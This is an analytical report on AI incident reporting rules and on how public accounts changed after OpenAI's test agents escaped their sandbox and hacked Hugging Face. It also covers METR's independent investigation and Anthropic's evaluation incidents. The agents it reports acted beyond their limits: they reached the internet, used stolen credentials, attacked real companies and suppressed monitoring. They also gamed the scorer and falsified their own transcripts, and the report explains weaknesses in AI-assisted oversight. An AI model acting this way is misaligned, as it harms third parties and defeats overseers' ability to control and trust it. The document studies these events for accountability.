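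Even a factual report can mislead people. India's investigators published a preliminary report a month after an Air India aircraft crashed in Ahmedabad on June 12, 2025. It said that both engines' fuel switches had moved to "cutoff" about a second apart, and that one pilot had asked the other why he had cut off the fuel. The other replied that he hadn't. The report didn't identify the speakers or explain why the switches had moved, but many news stories treated the exchange as a sign that a pilot had acted deliberately. The head of the US National Transportation Safety Board called such coverage premature and speculative.

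The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers cyber incidents at organisations such as power companies and hospitals, is closer to the AI rules. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, including whether it suspects a malicious act. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it must give a first assessment of severity and impact. The final report, with the likely root cause, is due a month after that assessment. If the incident is still ongoing, the organisation sends a progress report instead and the final report later. This design is sensible because each report covers what the organisation can reasonably be expected to know by then.

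### What short deadlines do to the reports

The main argument for short deadlines, as for publishing early, is that people can still act on the warning. In the traffic-light example, the city could switch the other junctions to fixed timings on day 5, which was 35 days before the engineers confirmed what had happened. SB 53's findings similarly justify prompt reports as a way to keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". An agency that receives early reports from several companies may notice a pattern that none of them can see alone. A three-day deadline also gives a company less time to settle on a flattering account.

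But a three-day deadline may also produce a report with almost nothing in it, because the people who understand the incident are busy containing it, and lawyers have good reason to remove any sentence that might later prove wrong or be used in court.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own statement to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that the 80 were cases OpenAI had reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. To avoid having their own reports used against them, other companies may decide to use a narrower definition when they count incidents.

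Reassuring public statements also carry risk. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI assured the public its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. The state also alleges that nobody knows the full extent of the problem because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations," according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

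The state sued under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance. It is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This exemption should protect a company whose careful first account turns out to be wrong.

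Confidentiality makes it hard to judge how well the reporting duty works. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. The incident may fit SB 53's deception category, depending on how the agents did this and how much danger it showed. The public can't look up whether OpenAI reported the incident to the state.

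In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI itself called in August for the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Requiring a follow-up report would probably help more than extending the deadline, since a thin first report does little harm if a fuller one has to follow. California could also copy NIS2's rule that reporting an incident does not by itself increase an organisation's liability.

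It is unclear whether Europe's reporting duties cover accidents during testing. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, a company might have no legal duty to report an agent that escaped from a test, even if it attacked someone else's computers. By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that formal investigations could begin that month.

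## The Hugging Face incident: how the public account changed in six weeks

California sued OpenAI over an attack that the companies involved had already described several times, in different ways, over the summer. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Without being told to, AI agents taking the test got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and datasets.

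### Two first disclosures

Hugging Face cut the intruder off on July 13 and disclosed the attack three days later. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. The company had found that the intruder accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, and was still working out whether it had also reached customers' data. Hugging Face had told law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

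Hugging Face didn't know which model the agents used. It said the model could have been a commercial one whose safety rules someone had bypassed, or a freely downloadable one without safety rules.

Both guesses were wrong. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI had been testing the models with reduced safeguards in what it called a "highly isolated environment", and they had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. It called the findings preliminary and said it was sharing them to help defenders. It gave no dates for the attack.

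The headline of OpenAI's statement described OpenAI and Hugging Face as working as partners, and the text invited other defenders to apply for special access to OpenAI's models. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". That seems a little harsh, since OpenAI publicly took responsibility within about a day of making the connection, but the statement left out a lot that OpenAI already knew.

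### Late July: dates, datasets and a redefined model

By July 24, OpenAI was promising a technical report but wouldn't say when it would publish it, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency" the next day.

Hugging Face published its own reconstruction first, on July 27, in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the summary. The company had recovered about 17,600 actions by the intruder, the first early on July 9 and the last on the afternoon of July 13. It could now answer the question it had left open on July 16: the only customer content the intruder had accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym and a related test. The intruder had also read some operational records of search queries.

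OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement on July 28. The "pre-release" model was in fact a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release and had since locked away. The agents had also used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the remaining two. On July 29 OpenAI named the outsiders helping with its review: the security company CrowdStrike, METR, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

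Reuters had meanwhile reported that the agents had reached Modal, a cloud computing company. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noticed that Hugging Face then quietly edited its reconstruction to clarify that nobody had hacked Modal itself. A Modal customer had left a program open to the internet, and the agents had used it as a base.

### August: a longer and less flattering history

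On August 5 OpenAI staff gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) used the video of the talk to put the events in order. The events began in May, two months before the break-in, when agents in training started leaving each other notes in the service they installed software from. By May 26 agents had used the same service to reach the internet. On July 4 they overloaded it and caused an outage. They also attacked OpenAI's own systems until July 19, six days after Hugging Face shut them out. *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that the outage prompted an internal investigation, which found that the agents had compromised the service.

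OpenAI's technical report of August 26 disclosed more warnings the company had missed. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 an alert led responders to ExploitGym agents using the package service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, but the agents were back online the next day.

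After the Black Hat talk, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI discovered the agents' messages in early July and shut the operation down. The August documents suggest the shutdown was less deliberate. OpenAI wiped the message board as a side effect of rebuilding the service, and it says the leaders handling the response didn't know about the board or understand its importance. On-call staff had identified the board eight days before that response began, but the information apparently hadn't spread far within the company.

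OpenAI also published a summary for general readers that day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The same sentence in the summary has "should have", which is much closer to an admission of fault. Metz and Stone's headline, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, goes further than either version, because OpenAI didn't say that an earlier response would have prevented the attack.

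The number of agents comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood after METR reviewed records at OpenAI's offices. It reports roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Hugging Face had referred to "the agent" in July, probably because much of the activity reached it through the same few outside accounts and servers.

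The table shows the main changes. The last column counts the days from the first account to the first change.

| Claim | First account | Later account | Kind of change | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which model attacked | July 16: unknown, but either a tricked commercial model or an unrestricted open one | July 21: OpenAI's own models, under test | Correction | 5 |
| The "pre-release" model | July 21: a pre-release model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol | July 28: a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. August 26: similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and responsible for most of the attack | Correction, then addition | 7 |
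| Other services | July 21: OpenAI mentioned no break-ins elsewhere | July 28: four accounts on four services | Addition | 7 |
| Number of agents | July 27: "the agent" | August 26: about 1,200 on the message board, about 700 of them in the attack | Correction | 30 |
| Dates | July 21: OpenAI gave none | July 27: July 9 to 13. August 26: internet access from July 8, break-in from July 11 to 13 | Addition | 6 |
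| Customer data | July 16: Hugging Face was still checking | July 27: five datasets and some operational records | Addition | 11 |
| Motive | July 21: to get the test's solutions | August 26: mainly to learn how the scorer worked | Correction, though OpenAI accepts only part of it | 36 |
| How OpenAI found out | July 21: its security team discovered the activity | August 5: it learned of the connection from Hugging Face's reply to a request | Correction | 15 |
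| The test environment | July 21: "highly isolated" | August 5: agents had reached the internet through the same package service in May | Reframing | 15 |

OpenAI labelled its July updates as updates, but it didn't present its later account of how it found out about the incident as a correction. A reader would have to compare the documents to notice that the later account corrected an earlier one.

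### When OpenAI connected its agents to the attack

On July 24 Reuters reported that OpenAI didn't realise its agents were responsible until after Hugging Face's July 16 notice. The story relied mostly on unnamed sources, and The Straits Times ran it as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters its reporting had "several inaccuracies" but didn't respond when asked to describe them. The next day OpenAI posted on X about the "speculative details" in circulation, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

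A month later, OpenAI's technical report confirmed the main point of the story. On July 17 OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. On July 19 an alert warned OpenAI of suspicious activity in its research systems, which it had no reason yet to connect with Hugging Face. It made the connection the next day, a week after the attack ended, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two that the intruder had used, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

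Reuters got some details wrong. It put the companies' first contact about the attack at around July 20, missing the customer inquiry of July 17, and it described a single agent. If OpenAI meant these errors, it could have corrected them in two sentences. By refusing to say what was inaccurate, OpenAI cast doubt on the whole story, including the part that was right.

OpenAI's statement of July 21 was more misleading. Directly after describing how a model broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But the July 19 alert was about a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, which, according to the technical report, played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face provided the information that linked the two. OpenAI's August summary also leaves this out and credits OpenAI's own investigation with making the connection.

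### Test answers or the scorer

OpenAI first explained the agents' behavior as an attempt to get the solutions to the test. Hugging Face reached the same conclusion in its reconstruction. METR and Redwood found that this explanation was mostly wrong, because the agents could already produce the answers.

In ExploitGym, an agent proves that it has broken into a program by submitting a piece of hidden data called a flag. Within hours of finding each other on the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had concluded from the paper about the test that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had got the flag in the intended way. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve that way, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer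 didn't run this check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

The investigators' initial mistake is understandable. An agent looking for solutions and an agent looking for clues about the scorer would search the same datasets, and Hugging Face had recovered mainly commands and messages. OpenAI had the agents' chains of thought, but it published its explanation a day after learning that its agents were involved, which was far too little time to read all the material.

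OpenAI now describes the agents' worries about the scorer in some detail, but still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. Both explanations could be right, since hundreds of agents needn't all have had the same motive. OpenAI describes one agent that broke into the program on Modal on July 9, hoping that an earlier agent had left a solution there. For the attack on Hugging Face, METR's explanation is better because it explains why agents that already had their flags kept going for days. But it depends on chains of thought, which can be incomplete.

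The difference matters for judging how serious the incident was. A company can deal with the theft of answers by storing them more securely, but agents that study the scorer and try to falsify the record of their own actions, as many of these did, could undermine almost any test. OpenAI had also reassured readers in July that the models were "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". By August it reported that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials for the group. METR found that some agents ran experiments for the group even though they risked failing their own tasks.

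*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) explains METR's finding well but calls the attack an "elaborate cover up", which readers might take to mean that the agents were hiding from people. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering their records were trying to deceive the automatic scorer.

### Which early claims were too firm

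Hugging Face mostly hedged well. On July 16 it said it was still checking customers' data, and 11 days later it reported what it had found. It qualified its account of the motive with "we believe" and "as far as we were able to infer", warning readers that the account might change. It stated firmly that AI agents had run the whole attack, and that claim was correct.

Hugging Face's account was weakest on the model. It said it didn't know which model the attacker had used, but then named two possibilities as if there were no others and concluded that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" either way. Few people would have guessed that the attack came from a leading developer's own safety test, but Hugging Face could have stopped at "we do not know". Its description of the damage was also incomplete. It had found access to "a limited set of internal datasets", but OpenAI's August report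 says the agents also downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI was careful about some things it couldn't yet know. It wrote that a combination of models was involved, "including" the two it described, and its president, Greg Brockman, stressed to Fortune that the company had mentioned only two of them. According to the August report, exactly two models were involved in the Hugging Face attack, so the hedge was harmless, though it left people unsure of the number for five weeks.

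OpenAI could have checked most of its overstatements internally. For example, it could have found out whether it planned to release a model without a forensic investigation. It called the test environment "highly isolated" 16 days after its responders had found agents in control of the package service. Even the phrase "all evidence suggests", which it used about the models' single-mindedness, was too strong because OpenAI had only begun to read the evidence.

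The July 28 update has a similar problem. OpenAI wrote that "based on our review to date" it had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. But on July 19 agents had gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and OpenAI had started rebuilding it well before the update. OpenAI may have meant only attacks on other companies, but it didn't say so. The qualifier "to date" didn't help readers, because it covered only what OpenAI might find later, and OpenAI already knew about the cluster.

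Some news reports made firmer claims than the statements they relied on. Hugging Face had written that the names and files of the five datasets *suggested* a connection to the tests. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* stated flatly that the datasets held ExploitGym solutions. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* treated OpenAI's two models as two agents. Forlini wrote in July that OpenAI had not intended any of the models for public release, although GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale.

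That July article also had a section headed "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task", which the chains of thought released in August contradict. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while a few others refused to take part because they considered it unethical. The heading was a natural guess while the public had only the agents' commands and a Hugging Face employee's remark that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

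### What was still missing

In July, Forlini listed the questions that were still open, chiefly when OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. The August report answered that question, but Forlini pointed out that it omitted the prompt, the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. Developers can use ExploitGym's standard prompts or write their own, and a prompt that pressed the agents to succeed by any means would put more of the blame on OpenAI. The company didn't respond to Fortune's question about the prompt. The report also identifies one of the affected services only as "Organization 1".

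The account kept changing after August 26. OpenAI had disclosed in the technical report that on May 13 an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed token to look for a biology file. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, told Reuters in September that he had found evidence of agents also taking over two user accounts on May 13 and sending oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to test them for weak points. Researchers who reviewed the evidence agreed, but stressed that there was no evidence that the probing had led to a breach.

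OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller found. Both statements can be true, but the August report described only a search for a file and did not mention a probe of the site. Reuters also reported that outsiders had by then found traces of OpenAI's agents elsewhere, including on a dormant German wiki, and that OpenAI had acknowledged some of these incidents only after others made them public.

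## Six days at OpenAI: an independent investigation with little time

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' motives comes from three people who worked in OpenAI's San Francisco offices for six days. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. On July 29, eight days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company and the investigators agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test had contributed.

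The investigators could read the agents' logs only on OpenAI's premises, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the material. The plan was for one two-day visit, but the investigators made three visits over two and a half weeks, and their account changed a lot each time.

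### Three visits

The first visit ran from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the team arrived thinking perhaps three models were involved and immediately saw that the incident was much bigger. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for broader data. Late on the last day, it handed over a full copy of the agents' main message board, which had about 1.2 million entries.

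The investigators sent OpenAI a draft on August 1. They wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, because they didn't know enough about how OpenAI had put the data together or how much was missing. On August 3 they proposed a wider data collection but said they could go ahead without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, since collecting everything would have taken much longer.

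On the second visit, August 5–6, the team learned that OpenAI had picked the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. That selection would tend to make the break-in look like the agents' main project. In the August 7 draft, the team could describe the basic kinds of message on the board and how agents had reasoned about whether the attack was wrong, but not how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. The agents had names and told each other to hold or go ahead, but Cotra said the team didn't know how much of this was functional and how much was "weird play-acting".

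For the third visit, August 15–16, OpenAI ran a plain search for agents that had used the main board during the incident, which produced 1,196 transcripts. Together with the earlier set, which partly overlapped, this gave the investigators about 1,300. They could find the agent that wrote a message and the agents that acted on it, and so follow a project from one agent to the next. They learned that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the board, was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of jobs, not a stage in some plan as they had assumed.

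Only this visit revealed that the agents had run large research projects over several days, with some success, and had falsified parts of their transcripts. The count of about 700 attackers also depends on the visit, because 285 transcripts are not enough to identify 700 agents.

If METR had published the August 7 draft, the public would have had an outside account almost three weeks sooner. METR warned in that draft that it might be missing important events, and the draft was in fact missing some. Waiting was probably right, because OpenAI had described the message board publicly on August 5 and defenders didn't urgently need a theory of the agents' motives. But some of the delay had little to do with the evidence. OpenAI's comments and redactions on the August 19 draft, and the revisions that followed, took a week, longer than the investigators had spent on site.

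### The completeness test

On August 3 OpenAI thought a wider search would take too long, but by August 12 it had collected a larger set. A simple test the investigators ran during the second visit probably changed its mind.

The investigators could check the transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, against the message board, which held messages from all the agents that used it. If the transcripts were complete, every message on the board would appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, excluding pieces of files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the source of each one. The share it could trace is an estimate of how much of the board's activity the transcripts covered.

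Fifteen of the 100 messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the search identified the agent that wrote the message in only three cases. OpenAI looked more closely at the same 15 and identified the agent in six. It then drew 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. On the third visit, the investigators tested the larger set with 100 messages on any subject. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and found an agent that had probably written six more.

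METR reported these counts without confidence intervals, which matter a lot for a sample of 15. For three messages out of 15, the top of the 95% interval is the coverage p at which a search would find three or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(15, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(15 − k) = 0.025, summing over k = 0, 1, 2, 3

This gives p ≈ 0.48. The bottom of the interval is about 0.04, the coverage at which a search would find three or more only 2.5% of the time. The same method gives the other intervals in the table.

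| Transcripts | Messages tested | Traced | 95% interval for coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 285 | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) | 4% to 48% |
| About 285, closer search by OpenAI | The same 15 | 6 (40%) | 16% to 68% |
| About 285, larger check by OpenAI | About 300 about the attack | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300 | 100 on any subject | 99 to an agent | 94.6% to nearly 100% |
| About 1,300 | The same 100 | 93 to an exact action | 86% to 97% |

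The first result suggested that most of the activity was missing, but coverage could have been anywhere from one twentieth to nearly half. After the closer search, it could have been as high as two thirds. OpenAI's larger check resolved the uncertainty. It measured coverage at 25%, but OpenAI estimated the true figure at roughly 30% because its search would have missed some matches.

The change from three to six wasn't due to chance, because the messages were the same. The first search had missed half of the authors that OpenAI later found. The intervals allow for an unlucky draw of messages but not for a poor search, and a poor search makes the transcripts look less complete than they are. A search can also make them look more complete than they are. In the last test, METR told the AI agent to try again with creative methods whenever it failed, and an agent with those instructions might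 report a match that isn't there.

METR concluded that the agents in its final set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity in the period. That is a fair best estimate, but a sample of 100 can't quite rule out 95% or slightly less. METR's detailed breakdown of the last test adds up to 101 messages instead of 100, perhaps because it counts a message from an automated script twice, but an error of one would make no real difference.

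The test can't detect messages that agents sent through other parts of the package service or by swapping files on outside websites. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that went through the package service. METR found this plausible but didn't check it carefully. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to some of its systems. Agents could have deleted messages before the copy was made, although METR saw no sign that any did.

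### Using AI to read the transcripts

Three people couldn't have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves, because many contained several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, reading them all would take one person about 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They described a type of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. Sol then went through every transcript in sections, listed the passages that seemed to match, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the top-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read the write-ups and checked what they could against the transcripts. They ran 12 of these sweeps on the full set but didn't have time to make much use of the results of three.

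The results depended heavily on how Sol interpreted the question. The final sweep found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while some earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. A sweep for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real.

Sol also made plain mistakes. While preparing an early chart, one agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to notice some of the errors and expect that others remain. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt describing the agents' reports as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

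The investigators were more worried that Sol described the agents in the transcripts too sympathetically. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second Sol agent review the case, and it suggested that the first may have *overstated* the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk told the reporters that the AI analysis was, above all, "very credulous".

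About 5% of the attackers were also agents running on Sol. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but Cotra told Patel that their method was "completely not robust" to an AI trying to hide the worst findings. Using another company's model would have reduced this worry, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

The AI's work proved more reliable where the investigators could compare it with correct answers. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so AI agents built a tool to estimate the times from clues such as a clock reading. The investigators tested it by hiding about 139,000 known times and having it predict them. The median error was 12 seconds, although the worst was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the tool's estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. The investigators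 needed Sol's judgement most on agents' motives, for which no such correct answers exist.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, or about 7%, an agent had made the record show a false result or a command that it hadn't run. The investigators could recognise these cases because the agents wrote about doing this in their chains of thought. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments. Better forgeries would be harder to notice, and Sol had missed at least one agent's forgeries. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

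Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the investigation tested, in the real world, the idea that people can use AI to defend themselves against rogue AI, and that the idea "came up short". That seems too strong. METR wrote that an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, and the errors METR found look like carelessness and gullibility, not sabotage. But if a future model did sabotage an investigation to protect other agents, investigators using this method might well miss it.

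### What the investigators couldn't examine

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13. METR's report gives June 26 to July 13, but almost all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. Either way, the investigators couldn't study the message boards that agents had set up during training in May, or the week after July 13, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

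Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the attack on OpenAI's systems probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. He has a good case, because an agent with administrator access inside an AI company could interfere with the systems meant to control it, which is arguably worse than reading another company's datasets. Platformer pointed out that the public doesn't know what happened after the agents gained that access, because METR couldn't investigate it and OpenAI wrote very little about it.

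The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned fixes. The investigators were not supposed to investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

The investigators also couldn't run the research prototype behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had restricted access to it and said even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked two companies, but it ruled out the most useful experiments. For example, the investigators suspected the agents cheated so persistently because many of their tasks were impossible, while other people thought a hacking test had primed the agents to hack. Cotra said someone would have to rerun the test with other kinds of impossible task to separate the two explanations.

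### How independent it was

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the agreement. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the published version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication, which may be partly why the two reports gave different main motives for the attack.

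To guard against silent censorship, METR states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing "important to our conclusions" apart from the removals the report discloses. Readers can therefore see roughly where the important gaps are, but they can't always judge them. One of METR's calculations suggested that 7.5% of the agents' activity on the board was missing because their virtual computers had been reset. METR thinks the true figure is 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted the reasons, so readers have to take the lower number on trust.

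METR's investigators acknowledged in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this concern affected their "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their main conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing the concern, but it means OpenAI influenced the report even where it made no requests.

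Several critics thought the terms were too restrictive. Under the heading "Scoped to fail", the Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* blamed the terms, not the investigators. It said they had about a thousand transcripts out of many thousands and a seven-day window in an incident that lasted months, and that much of the data arrived near the end. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, noted that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have trade secrets to protect.

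METR responds that early access is very valuable even when limited. OpenAI was still investigating when the team arrived, its staff answered questions during an unusually busy period, and it supplied more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted. METR called this "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. An OpenAI spokesperson also called it an important precedent and said the company would use what it had learned to support future investigations.

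The results support METR to a fair degree. The investigators contradicted OpenAI's published explanation of the motive, and OpenAI twice gave them more data after they pointed out what was missing. OpenAI would have had little reason to provide that data if it wanted only a friendly report. But the critics are right about the choice of questions. Although METR could reach its own conclusions about the week it examined, OpenAI decided that nobody outside the company would examine the following week.

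OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors were better in some respects. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI still has a say over which staff some of the assessors can speak to.

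### Quick facts first, causes later

On July 28, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR had published its own plan for investigating such incidents. The Decoder summarises the plan in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. AI companies would keep a record of cases in which agents act against people's intentions and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

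A narrow inquiry could come first and quickly give the public basic facts, such as which models were involved, what safeguards were on, how the agents reasoned, and whether they deceived anyone or worked together. A full study that also covered the causes could take weeks or months. It would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause.

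For the full study, the investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. The most thorough method is an ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes.

The six days at OpenAI were roughly the first stage of this plan. So far, only OpenAI has attempted the second. It reported that agents had cheated in increasingly complex ways during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced this. It also found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, which none of its models had ever solved, made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Since these were only 22% of the test, impossible or very hard tasks probably did drive agents to the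 board.

But this is OpenAI's analysis of its own training, and an association between hard tasks and cheating doesn't show what would have happened with different training. OpenAI says it has quarantined the model's weights, which suggests that it still has them and could let outside investigators rerun the model under controlled conditions.

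## Anthropic's evaluation incidents: three became four and the cause was revised

OpenAI's announcement that its agents had attacked Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own test records for similar incidents. The search began on Thursday, July 23, 2026, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day because some transcripts suggested that Claude had reached the internet. By Friday it had identified three incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. It began notifying the organisations on Monday, July 27, and disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

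All three incidents happened in exercises that an outside company, Irregular, had built for Anthropic. Claude had to get a hidden piece of text from a fictional organisation's machine. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The prompt also contained no limits on where Claude could look.

In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the text from its assigned target, found a real company with almost the same name, and broke into that company instead. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost its target partway through, attacked an unrelated company, and stopped once it recognised the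 company was real.

Most of this account has held up, but Anthropic wrote that the affected organisations had not detected the activity when it had been able to contact only two of the three. Anthropic also described the data that Opus 4.7 had taken but did not mention that the model had deleted a user's account. It disclosed the deletion in a second report on September 9.

### The transcripts that the first search missed

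Anthropic had searched 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them were part of an incident. Spot checks are nearly useless for cases this rare. If a reviewer reads n runs chosen at random, the chance of missing all six is approximately

(1 − n/141,006)^6

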